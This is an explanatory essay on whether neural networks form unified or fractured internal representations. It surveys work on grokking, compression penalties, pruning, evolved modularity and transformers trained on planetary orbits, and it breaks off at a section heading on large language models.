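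Modular arithmetic could directly test whether two mechanisms merge. Power and colleagues note that, leaving out zero, multiplication modulo a prime p is the same operation as addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them adds the exponents and gives 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers could teach a network addition with one set of symbols and multiplication with another until it had a working mechanism for each, then train it on both for a long time. If the mechanisms merged, disabling the part responsible for addition would also disable multiplication.

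### Where data stay scarce

Kumar and colleagues' most serious objection to relying on more data is that data are sparse at the frontier of knowledge, where good representations matter most. Representations there may stay fractured even if ample data unifies them everywhere else. They also doubt that grokking happens often when a model is developing many abilities at once. Even if grokking were reliable, they would prefer a way of learning that didn't require repairing representations later.

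The critical dataset size makes the objection about scarcity more precise. If a rule appears in too few examples, a network can memorise them more efficiently than it can learn the rule, and longer training does not change that. Adding a trillion words about other subjects may not help either, if none of those subjects depends on the rule.

The argument is weaker when the frontier uses familiar rules. In the model with nine calculus topics, the network produces 0.9 of the correct output for a tenth topic that shares the link, before it is trained on any examples from that topic. With only one earlier topic, it would produce 0.5. Plentiful data elsewhere can thus help where data are scarce, and Kumar's team accept that general principles from outside a sparse area can work within it. They worry that a fractured network will apply those principles only in some subjects. The argument is therefore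 strongest for regularities that are new, and for familiar ones that the network never unified.

### Two skulls, four skulls, eight

Kumar and colleagues propose a way to test whether more data would repair the fracture in their own image networks. A network would learn to draw two skulls instead of one, then four, eight and so on, with an extra input to select the skull. It might eventually encode symmetry once and use it for every skull, or it might draw them all accurately while its representation became even more fractured. Sheppard and colleagues list follow-up studies of image networks, but these deal with other questions, such as rebuilding Picbreeder, smoothing the hidden maps, and varying depth and sparsity.

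Suppose a network needs h units of capacity to encode half a skull and m units to encode the rule that one half mirrors the other. Encoding both halves of n skulls separately takes 2nh units, while using the rule takes nh + m. If m is three times h, the two are equal at three skulls, and at eight the rule takes 11h instead of 16h. The saving never reaches one half, because the network must still encode half of each new skull. In modular addition the saving has no such limit, because the rule covers every new sum without using more capacity. The pull towards symmetry could therefore be weaker than the pull that drives grokking, and it would exist only if something in training, such as weight decay, favours solutions that use less capacity. It would make sense to run the test both with and without weight decay.

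Accuracy on the training skulls could not show whether the representation had been repaired, so a better test would be to train the finished network on the left half of a new skull and see what it draws on the right.

The starting point matters too. One network could learn eight skulls from random weights, while another starts as the fractured single-skull network and then learns the other seven. If only the first developed a symmetric internal representation, more data could prevent a fracture but not repair one, and the training path would still matter.

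## Can a training method be designed to produce structured representations?

Training methods can, to some extent, be designed to produce structured representations. Researchers have changed a network's loss, depth or wiring and obtained hidden activity that looks more regular than ordinary training produces. The most ambitious method trains a second network to score how regular the first one is. With this method, a network that draws the Picbreeder butterfly became more symmetric inside, and a transformer grokked in 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. It is less clear whether the resulting representations are unified and factored or only look tidy.

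### A second network that scores the first

Sheppard and colleagues call their method a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. If the bottleneck carries only two numbers, a small autoencoder can reproduce a set of long inputs accurately only when they have a lot in common. The main network learns its task as usual, but its loss also includes the autoencoder's error in copying its hidden activity:

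total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the activity and the copy, and λ sets its weight in the main network's loss. The main network can therefore lower its loss by doing the task better or by making its activity easier to compress.

The network could also lower the error just by shrinking all its activations. To prevent this, the researchers subtract each unit's average over the training batch and divide by its standard deviation, so that only a change in the pattern of activity can lower the error. For example, activations of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do activations of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06.

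A strong penalty at the start might stop the main network from learning its task, so λ begins at zero and rises gradually. For the butterfly, λ stayed at zero for 1,000 steps and reached its full value at step 5,000 of 50,000.

Each step first updates the main network with the autoencoder fixed, then updates the autoencoder with the main network fixed. The autoencoder learns only from the cases it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, the most irregular activity would produce the largest errors, and the autoencoder would adapt to the irregularities instead of discouraging them. Because it learns selectively, badly reconstructed activity continues to be penalized until the main network changes it.

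### Within one unit or across a layer

One layer's activity can be arranged in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each hidden unit. One version of the method compresses the columns. For the butterfly, each column is a unit's hidden map, with one value for each of the 65,536 pixels, and the autoencoder has to compress it to two numbers. This encourages the units' maps to come from a small family. The other version compresses the rows, each of which holds the layer's response to one pixel. This encourages the units in a layer to vary together in only a few ways.

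The column version's autoencoder grows with the number of possible inputs. For the butterfly, it has 65,536 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 units on each side of the bottleneck, and 65,536 outputs. That is about 16.8 million weights for a network that draws one small picture. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this version. The row version needs only one slot per hidden unit, so it is more plausible for large models, although Sheppard and colleagues have tried neither version on one.

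The idea has precedents. The researchers note that in 2019 Riddhish Bhalodia and colleagues trained a network alongside a nonlinear autoencoder, much as in the row version. The new parts include the selective updates, the column version and the aim of producing a UFR.

### A more symmetric butterfly

Sheppard and colleagues trained the layered butterfly architecture without a penalty and with each of the penalty's two versions. Under both versions, the hidden maps were symmetric more often than in the ordinary network. The column version produced many regular maps that were near duplicates, and the row version produced many that showed the butterfly's main shape.

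These results come from the successful runs. The quality of the representation depended on the random starting weights, and with unlucky weights or poorly chosen settings the network failed to draw the butterfly properly. Even the networks chosen for display drew its small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did, so some of their tidiness may have come from losing detail. In the original comparison, by contrast, the evolved and trained networks produced matching pictures.

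The researchers judged these networks by their hidden maps and did not report weight sweeps, which would be better evidence. For example, the maps alone don't show whether the near-duplicates are harmless copies that pass a value from one layer to the next, as in the evolved networks, or a fracture, in which several units produce the same shape through separate weights.

### Grokking in 8,000 steps

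In the second test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on Power and colleagues' division task and recorded when it first got at least 99% of the unseen problems right. They ran each setting eight times. With weight decay alone, the transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to reach that accuracy.

In a transformer, attention weights determine how strongly each position in a sequence draws on the others. The team applied the penalty either to the hidden units or to the attention weights at the equals sign, where the network predicts the answer. They also ran two controls with the same autoencoder, one in which it kept its random starting weights throughout and one in which it learned from all the activity instead of the best-reconstructed part.

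| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective learning | Fixed random weights | Learning from everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 | 92,000 | 79,000 |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | only 1 run of 8 grokked | 38,000 |
| All hidden units in a layer, per problem | 31,000 | 41,000 | 59,000 |
| All attention weights in a layer, per problem | 13,000 | 33,000 | 41,000 |

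The figures are median steps to grok, and all runs used weight decay. Every run grokked within the 150,000-step limit except for the one failure marked in the table and one of the eight runs in the top left cell.

The gains were larger without weight decay. The ordinary transformer took a median of 1.255 million steps, while the fastest version of the penalty took 11,000, about 114 times fewer. But two of the eight runs with that version did not generalise within four million steps. Compressing all of a layer's attention weights together was slightly slower, at 16,000 steps, but worked in all eight runs. Compressing each hidden unit separately worked in only one run of eight.

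These comparisons count training steps rather than computing time, and each step includes the autoencoder's computation. The team tuned the penalty's settings by trial and error, but chose the weight decay partly because it made the baseline grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. A baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap.

Speed is also only indirect evidence about representation. The ordinary transformer had also generalised by the end, so the experiment does not show that the penalty produced a better final representation than weight decay. Other methods speed up grokking without scoring hidden activity. In 2024, Jaerin Lee and colleagues did so by amplifying the part of the gradient that changes slowly from step to step. Sheppard and colleagues quote a speedup of about 13.6 times for that method without weight decay, though on a different setup.

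### Why would a random autoencoder help?

When the autoencoder compressed a whole layer of hidden units, a version with fixed random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000, and training the autoencoder cut it further to 31,000. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the autoencoder to learn anything about regularity. Learning mattered more for attention weights, where the random version cut the median to 33,000 steps and training cut it to 13,000.

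Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a random bottleneck may still push the network's activity to differ between problems in only a few ways, which would favour one method for all problems over a separate response to each. Normalisation fixes the overall size of the activity, so the network can reduce the error only by moving towards patterns that the random weights produce. This constraint is crude and did not help when the autoencoder processed one component at a time.

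Across a layer, an autoencoder that learned from everything did worse than one that learned nothing. This fits the worry that an autoencoder that learns from everything would adapt to the irregular activity and so reduce the pressure on that activity. The selective rule therefore seems to be an important part of the method.

### Limiting the number of directions

A simpler penalty needs no second network. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) finds the d directions along which a layer's activity varies most, as in PCA, and penalizes the total variance in all the others. The penalty starts after a period of ordinary training and rises smoothly to full strength.

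Kazanskii tracks the number of directions in use with a measure called effective dimensionality,

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

where each μ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with equal variance give D = 4. In the earlier example of a layer that carries 3e and h, the variances are 9 and 1, so D is 100/82, or about 1.2, although the layer still represents two features.

On addition modulo 97, an ordinary layered network took an average of 362,100 steps to grok with weight decay and 6,900 with the penalty added, about 52 times fewer. Transformers gained much less, with their average falling from 66,400 steps to 33,000. The gains on division and on combining permutations were smaller still. Kazanskii points out that the transformers were already faster, which left less room for improvement.

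In every run that grokked, effective dimensionality fell before the network generalised, and in the ordinary networks it fell long before. Their deepest layer lost half its effective dimensionality after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but they generalised only after about 250,000 to 500,000. Low-dimensional activity might be necessary for generalisation, but it is evidently not enough on its own.

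Too much compression also did harm. In layers of 128 units, limits of 8 or fewer directions made grokking slower and less reliable, while limits of 16 to 64 worked well, with the best average at 64. The networks may have needed more than 8 directions because the Clock method uses two for each circle, so a network with five circles, like Nanda and colleagues', would need ten. This is only a guess, because Kazanskii did not work out which method these networks learned.

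### Choosing the depth and the wiring

One can also restrict the network, rather than change the loss, so that fewer disorderly solutions fit. Do and colleagues report that this works only within a narrow range for networks that draw pictures. Their method of pruning near-duplicate units produced organised features in a 12-layer network trained on the skull image, but the features were fractured again with 11 or 13 layers. The optimiser Muon, which makes the directions within each weight update more nearly perpendicular, also gave cleaner features than Adam.

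They explain this with a counting argument. The more layers and units a network has, the more ways it can build the same part twice or spread it over many units, so orderly solutions become a smaller share of the total. For a task with three parts that combine in pairs, they predict that the best network has two hidden layers of six units. In a test with small networks that added up striped patterns, the proportion of orderly results peaked at a width of six, as predicted, and fell in wider networks.

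The theory is less convincing than the test. In the paper's table, the share of orderly solutions for that ideal network is only 0.0026, yet one step of the explanation treats it as close to 1. The test also counts a network as orderly if each first-layer unit responds mainly to one pattern, but units that respond to two things can still allow separate control of each, as the hair and foliage example showed.

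A more practical difficulty is that the right depth depends on the picture. Do and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for predicting it, but a network with many tasks may have no single right depth. When they trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to choose between them, pruning produced no organised features. This result is discouraging for the proposal to train one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, although skulls have far more in common with each other than with an apple.

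Pruning can also separate skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes a penalty that aligns the skills to be kept with parts of a network that pruning can isolate, while the network unlearns the rest. This method addresses the "factored" half of the ideal more directly than compression does. The paper also reports that when skills depend on one another, training on a broad range of data can act as a curriculum and greatly speed up learning, so mixed data does not always prevent a network from learning skills in a useful order.

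### Modularity in evolved networks

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved networks whose goal kept changing, for example from computing (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) to computing (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). The goals shared subproblems, and the networks evolved separate modules for these, which let them adapt quickly after each switch. Networks evolved towards a fixed goal usually ended up without clear modules. This supports the idea that the sequence of tasks shapes a network's structure, although the sequence here alternated between equally hard goals instead of building from simple to complex.

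Jeff Clune, who later co-wrote the original paper on FER, obtained modular networks without changing the goal. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), he, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson selected networks for performance and also penalized connections. The resulting networks were more modular than those selected for performance alone, and they adapted to new goals more readily. So a simple penalty could produce some of the structure that a special training history produces, at least in a network's wiring.

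However, a network can have separate modules without having a unified representation. For example, a network that detects objects on the left and right of an image might have one module for each side. If the objects on the two sides were mirror images, the network would have learned the same rule twice. This duplication would make the network fractured, even though it is factored into separate modules.

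### Measuring fracture by machine

A penalty can work only as well as the measure it uses. Kevin Xu's undergraduate thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026), addresses this problem. According to Sheppard and colleagues, it applies tools from image analysis, such as total variation, to the activity of networks that draw pictures.

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so fine ripples raise it quickly. Along one row of pixels, ten ripples that each rise and fall by 0.1 add up to 2, as much as a smooth climb from −1 to 1. This makes total variation good at detecting the ripples in the trained skull network, but it does not detect symmetry. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the lopsided map x climbs by 2, while the symmetric map |x| falls by 1 and rises by 1, so both score 2. If we first rescale the maps to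 the same variance, the symmetric one scores twice as high and looks worse. The share of activity that is mirror-symmetric does distinguish the maps, since it is 0 for x and 1 for |x|.

The vision-language score that Do and colleagues use comes closer to the definition of fracture because it tests changes to weights. But their paper describes the judge's question in two ways. In the main text, it is the question given earlier, whether the altered picture still shows the object. In the appendix, the judge is told to look for a meaningful change, such as a part appearing or an object turning into something else, and to disregard noise and slight distortions.

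A weight that does nothing passes only under the first of the two questions. A weight that destroys the skull should fail under the first but might pass under the second, because the object's identity has changed. Scores from this method are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question was used, and a useful measure would have to give high scores specifically to coherent change.

### Is compressible activity unified?

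Sheppard and colleagues hypothesize that regular activity is essential to a good representation, but they do not claim that compressibility and UFR are the same. They compare two students with the same exam score, only one of whom can explain her answers to her classmates, and suggest that activity another network can easily model may be a similar sign of understanding. Unlike the classmates, who can ask about new cases, the autoencoder only receives activity from the training inputs.

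In the earlier example of 2|x|, Network B's two units are relu(x) and relu(−x). As x goes from −1 to 1, relu(−x) falls to zero and then relu(x) rises, so their activations trace an L-shaped line. Both can be computed from x, so a nonlinear autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck could in principle reproduce them perfectly, just as it could reproduce Network A's single |x| unit. The penalty therefore would not push the fractured Network B to change.

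Kazanskii's linear penalty distinguishes the two, but not helpfully. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, Network B's activity varies in two directions. The difference between the units equals x and has a variance of 0.167 (measured along a direction of length one), while their sum equals |x| and has a variance of 0.042. If the limit is one direction, the penalty applies to the sum, because it varies less. But the output, 2|x|, depends only on the sum, not the difference. The task loss would counteract the penalty, so training could still succeed, but the example shows that the direction with the least variance may be the one that represents the regularity.

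Compression rewards a network for encoding shared things once, but it can also encourage the network to entangle separate things that usually occur together. Suppose hair brightness and foliage brightness each have a variance of 1 across the training pictures and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum then accounts for 95% of the variance and their difference for 5%. A network pushed to represent both with one direction would keep the sum and drop the difference. Without the difference, it couldn't change the hair without also changing the foliage.

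The size of the bottleneck is also weaker evidence of structure than it seems. Every division problem consists of two numbers, so a powerful enough autoencoder could reproduce any activity from a two-number code, even the activity of a network that had memorised every answer. The penalty works because a small autoencoder cannot learn an arbitrary code. It therefore measures how easily one particular kind of network can model the activity, which may often correlate with regularity but will depend on the autoencoder's design.

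*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* describes the underlying problem in terms of equivalence. More representations are interchangeable if they only have to agree on observed data than if they also have to agree after interventions. A penalty meant to encourage agreement after interventions would have to disturb the network during training. Braun and colleagues' result for linear networks suggests that adding random noise to the weights is one way to do this. This method is worth comparing with an autoencoder on the butterfly, using weight sweeps to judge both.

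### If a penalty is enough, does the path matter?

Kumar and colleagues thought that Picbreeder's open-ended search probably explained much of its networks' good structure, but the results with UFOs suggest that gradient descent with an added penalty may be able to reach similar representations. If weight sweeps and retraining tests confirm this, human breeders, growing networks and a special order of targets are all unnecessary, though any of them could still help. A good order and a good penalty might be alternative ways to get the same result.

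Sheppard and colleagues describe the penalty as pulling training onto a better path. Any change to the loss alters the path, but this penalty also changes which networks have the lowest loss. If two networks draw the same butterfly, the one with more compressible activity now has a lower total loss, so the penalty directly pushes training towards it, whatever was learned first. Similarly, in the model of arithmetic and calculus, a little weight decay led to the same division of labour for every order of learning.

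The narrower claim about conventional SGD is unaffected either way, because it concerns training towards a fixed objective, whereas a UFO's objective changes as the autoencoder learns.

Timing still mattered in these experiments. In Kazanskii's networks, the penalty worked best when it began after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. Starting it at step 500 or 1,000 made grokking slower and less predictable, and starting it after step 4,000 also caused delays. The best schedule let the network fit its examples first and then pushed it toward structure. UFOs follow the same sequence, with a shorter initial period. In the skull's ancestry, by contrast, symmetry came long before the skull. If the penalty produces representations as good as the skull's, a network does not have to learn the regularity first to get them.

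Researchers could test how much the path matters once a penalty is available by comparing two networks. The first would be the butterfly network that ordinary training has already fractured, trained further with the penalty on. The second would have the penalty almost from the start. If the wings changed together in weight sweeps of both networks, the early path would not have mattered. If they did so only in the second, a penalty could prevent fracture but not repair it. Switching the penalty off for a final period of training would then show whether the structure lasts without it.

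## Is grasping a regularity different in kind from fitting statistics?

Grasping a regularity is probably not different in kind from fitting statistics, because a rule is itself a statistical pattern. Some rules show up only after a learner has re-described its inputs, but gradient descent can find those too. Good predictions don't show whether a network stores a rule once and reuses it, which is a separate question. In one test, a transformer predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly but failed to apply Newton's law of gravitation when researchers retrained it to predict forces.

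### Who draws the contrast?

A system can be competent because its outputs match how often patterns occur in its training data or, at the other extreme, because it encodes a rule once and uses that encoding wherever the rule applies. These extremes have no settled names ("regularity-based intelligence" is not an established term), and people describe the contrast differently.

For Kumar and colleagues, a network "knows" that a skull is symmetric if its weights express the two sides' shared pattern only once. They compare this to understanding how to multiply rather than memorising the answers to many multiplication problems. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley imagines someone who can recognise and describe faces but hasn't realised that they are symmetric. This person seems competent but would have to start almost from scratch with each new kind of face. Stanley is contrasting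 good and bad representations that produce the same right answers, not rules and statistics.

Budd and Scarfe (2026) contrast pattern matching with understanding how an idea developed in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*. They describe an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see, and say that it has "merely memorised statistical correlations". They also say that a forger may copy the Mona Lisa perfectly and still be hopeless at painting a new portrait. They quote Stanley's remark that choosing a symmetric ancestor of the skull "caused symmetry to be locked into the representation".

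Budd and Scarfe also show why it is hard to say what "just statistics" means. They cite Timothy Nguyen's finding that fewer than 400 simple rules about short runs of text could match a small language model's next-word predictions 78% of the time. They point out that this describes the predictions but doesn't explain how the model selects the right rule each time. A person who had to take 80% of their words from lists made by such rules could still write an original story.

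### Patterns that appear only after recoding

Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, make the contrast more exact. They call a regularity type-1 if it shows directly in how often particular inputs and outputs occur together, and type-2 if it appears only after the learner recodes the inputs, for instance by replacing two numbers with their difference.

The simplest example is parity on two bits, or XOR.

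| First bit | Second bit | Difference (ignoring sign) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1. Either bit alone therefore predicts the answer no better than guessing, but knowing whether the two bits differ predicts it every time. With longer strings, even knowing all the bits but one lets you predict the answer only half the time, because the last bit can flip it.

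Clark and Thornton note that the recoded pattern is still a frequency. Their distinction is therefore between two ways a statistical pattern can be present in data, and it depends on how the data are encoded. If the inputs had been the first bit and the difference, the same rule would have been directly visible. Mirror symmetry is similar, since replacing x with |x| gives the two halves of a picture the same code.

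For Clark and Thornton, the important difference is the size of the search. A dataset has a limited number of direct frequencies to check, but it has infinitely many possible recodings, because any program that transforms the inputs is one. They conclude that no general learning method can search these recodings reliably in a realistic time.

They tested this on four-bit parity, which has 16 cases. They trained small networks with many different architectures on 12 of the cases and held out the other four. The networks usually learned the 12 within 1,000 passes through the data, but they never did much better than chance on the four held out.

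The missing cases make this test harder than it looks. If the row for two 1s is missing from the two-bit table, the answer is 1 in the only remaining case where the first bit is 1, and likewise for the second bit. A learner relying on these direct frequencies would have strong reason to answer 1 for two 1s, but the correct answer is 0. Leaving out a single case of four-bit parity creates a weaker bias of the same kind. For any given bit position, seven of the remaining cases match the missing case, and four of those have the opposite answer while three have the same one.

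Grokking suggests that Clark and Thornton were too pessimistic in thinking that neither more training nor different settings could overcome this failure. Two-bit parity is addition modulo 2, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned addition modulo 113. Knowing only one of the two numbers leaves all 113 sums equally likely, so that task also has no direct regularity. The network solved it by recoding numbers as positions on circles. Gradient descent can therefore find a hidden regularity, at least with enough data and suitable settings.

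### How earlier learning shrinks the search

Clark and Thornton propose learning in stages to address the search problem. The learner uses each recoding it has mastered as a new input, which may make the next regularity easier to find.

Suppose a network has already learned to detect whether the first two bits differ and whether the last two differ. Four-bit parity then becomes two-bit parity on those two features, so the network needs to see only four combinations instead of 16 cases. Of the 1,820 ways to hold out four of the 16 cases, only four remove a combination completely. In all the others, the 12 training cases are enough to determine the missing answers, whereas without the features the same 12 cases slightly favor the wrong answers.

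Clark and Thornton give a larger illustration using poker. The inputs are 20 numbers that give the rank and suit of each card in two hands, and the output is whether the first hand wins. Single cards reveal little about which hand wins. Clark and Thornton show how a learner that can only subtract numbers and test whether they are equal could build a detector for a straight, because each card's rank in a straight is one higher than the last. It could build another detector for two pairs, then combine them to detect when a straight beats two pairs. They did not train a network to do this.

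They add that the learner must be able to use these detectors outside the problem that produced them, which is close to what Kumar's team mean by a unified representation. This is a further requirement because a network could solve parity in two tasks with two separate difference detectors. It would have found the hidden regularity twice, but its representation would be fractured.

The argument gives a good reason why order *could* matter, but its evidence is weaker. Clark and Thornton rely partly on Elman's finding that networks needed to start small to learn a grammar, and Rohde and Plaut's simulations later contradicted that finding.

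### Can a preference for simplicity produce a rule?

If a rule is a pattern in suitably recoded data, a statistical learner needs only a preference for that pattern over the many others that fit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a "soft inductive bias" provides this preference. The learner can represent almost any function but favors simple ones, and uses a complicated one only if simpler ones don't fit the data.

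Wilson's main example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, fitted with the loss

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Higher powers of x cost more, so the fit uses them less. Suppose there are three data points, at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x goes through all of them, but so does every curve of the form ax + (1 − a)x³. Among these, the penalty is smallest when

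a = γ²/(γ² + 1)

With γ = 2, the result is 0.8x + 0.2x³, which gives 3.2 at x = 2, compared with 2 for the line. With γ = 10, it is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which gives 2.06 at x = 2. As the preference gets stronger, the learner comes closer to the simple rule without switching abruptly from fitting points to following a line.

A network can also learn a symmetry from only a soft preference for it. Wilson cites networks that model molecules and had a soft preference for treating rotated inputs consistently. They became almost perfectly consistent after very little data, and often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in.

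The same idea would repair the behaviour of Network B, which computes 2|x| with separate weights u and v for the two sides. Suppose we penalise the squared difference between u and v, then retrain the network to a slope of 3 using only positive examples. The loss is lowest when u and v are both 3, so the negative side also becomes correct, whereas without the penalty v stayed at 2. The network still has two weights, but training one now changes the other too. However, the symmetry comes from the designer, who chose which weights to pair.

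Wilson also explains generalisation with a long-established kind of mathematical guarantee. When error runs from 0 to 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model's function. If K is 10,000, n is a million and δ is 0.05, the error on new data is at most about 5.9 percentage points above the training error. A model with billions of weights can therefore have a strong guarantee if its function compresses well.

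This guarantee doesn't settle the dispute about representations. It covers new data from the same source as the training examples, not new tasks. Also, K depends only on the function, so the evolved and trained skull networks have the same K if they draw exactly the same picture. Wilson does not claim that the guarantee settles the dispute, and lists representation learning among the things that make deep learning relatively distinctive.

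### Is understanding the same as compression?

Some researchers say that intelligence is just compression. Kumar and colleagues disagree, because the smallest network that can draw a skull might lack useful separate controls for the jaw and eyes. They think a good representation must be compact and also factored into separate controls like these.

Their argument works for a single picture. Suppose a complete description of a face takes 1,000 bits, a rule for moving its jaw takes 50 more, and each jaw position takes 8. For one picture, including the rule and a jaw position adds 58 bits, so the best compression leaves the rule out.

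Compression can favour a separate control for the jaw when there are several pictures to compress. Two faces that differ only in the jaw take 2,000 bits to describe separately, but only 1,066 bits to describe as one face, a rule for the jaw and two jaw positions. Whether compression produces factored representations therefore depends on how much the relevant parts vary in the data.

Kumar's team anticipate this reply. They accept that many examples of an opening mouth could help, but find it surprising that the Picbreeder networks developed useful controls without a large set of them. However, people probably looked at around a thousand variants on the way to the skull, at 15 pictures in each of 74 generations. This variation affected which networks survived, although none of it was training data, and a compressor given only the finished skull has no access to that history.

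### Good orbits, wrong forces

Optimists can also make a stronger claim, that a model which predicts well enough must discover the underlying rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this claim as the premise of foundation models, large models adapted to many tasks. Accurate prediction doesn't logically guarantee a particular mechanism, because Networks A and B give identical outputs for every input with different mechanisms. But learning to predict might still lead a model to the rule in practice, and Vafa and colleagues tested this using planetary motion.

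They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave the model 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

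Next they trained the model on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

The five formulas show that the model did not apply Newton's law, but they don't show that it contains five laws of its own. They all describe samples from the same retrained model, and a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions don't follow a compact law.

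The comparison with the simpler method seems fair even though a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have worked it out. For our solar system, the team rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the transformer still failed. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where the masses are much easier to infer from the orbits, and again recovered a wrong law.

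Models trained on game records of Othello, a board game, gave a similar result. They nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged, because it had kept the information it needed to predict moves but lost some other information about the board.

But training on moves did teach the models something they could reuse. On a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board, a transformer trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Yet the trained transformer scored no better on Vafa's measure of whether a model treats identical boards alike, and worse on the companion measure of whether it tells different boards apart. So a model can score low on these measures and still have learned something general.

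In a small additional test, the team gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the latter numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. This is limited evidence about whether the models could apply Newton's law, because they first had to recognise that it was relevant.

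### Did the model need a shorter memory?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to details of the training setup. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's codes still gave only a rough map of space. They argue that a model can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it represents distance badly.

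They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the models could use, and used linear probes to check what the models represented. A probe score of 1 means a perfect readout.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
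| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model represented the force almost perfectly when it had a short memory, but with a long memory it instead represented the planet's elliptical path, which Johannes Kepler described before Newton explained it. The long-memory model also predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

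The more accurate model represented the force less well, which counts against the claim that better prediction leads to deeper laws. This result also complicates the contrast between rules and statistics, because Kepler's ellipse is also a compact rule. A model that uses it has grasped a real regularity, though not one that describes forces in general.

The success with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For small time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

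next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so only the acceleration is left to work out. In Liu's simulations, the sun's pull always had the same strength and the time step was 0.2, so at a distance of 1 the straight-line guess would miss by about 0.04. A model with only two positions has to calculate this correction, which is proportional to the force, to predict well.

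A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model would use it for another task. Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa's retraining test, so they have not shown that the short-memory model would apply Newton's law elsewhere. They expect models that represent forces to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

### Kind, degree or measurement?

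The rule in two-bit parity is a statistical pattern both before and after a learner recodes the input. Grasping the rule can feel different in kind from fitting statistics because recoding can change performance abruptly. The learner goes from guessing to certainty once it represents the difference between the bits. But a recoding can develop gradually, as the circular code did in Nanda's network.

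Reuse is also a matter of degree. One can measure it by correcting a skill in one setting and seeing how much of the correction carries over to another. In the earlier model of arithmetic and calculus, the share that carried over ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the order of learning, the number of topics and whether weight decay was used. Nothing in the model singles out a point on this scale where fitting becomes grasping.

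Part of the dispute is therefore about measurement. All versions of that model have nearly the same accuracy on familiar tasks, but they differ greatly in how well their skills carry over. People who say that a network merely fits statistics often mean that its skills carry over badly, and researchers can test that claim without settling what understanding is.

The orbit models would be a good way to test this, and also whether order matters. Researchers could train one transformer with a memory of two positions and then lengthen that memory to 100, much as Elman gradually extended his networks' memory. A second transformer would have a memory of 100 positions throughout. Once both predicted orbits equally well, researchers could train each on a few forces, as Vafa's team did, and see which one's predictions of the remaining forces came closer to Newton's law.

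## Are large language models fractured inside, and does it limit them?

Large language models probably have some fractured representations and some well-organised ones, but nobody has measured how common each kind is or shown that fracture limits the best models. Those models still get some easy questions wrong after answering close variants correctly, which might be a symptom of fracture. But Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to do the most damage at the frontier of knowledge, and in 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

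### Pencils, chickens and bags of heuristics

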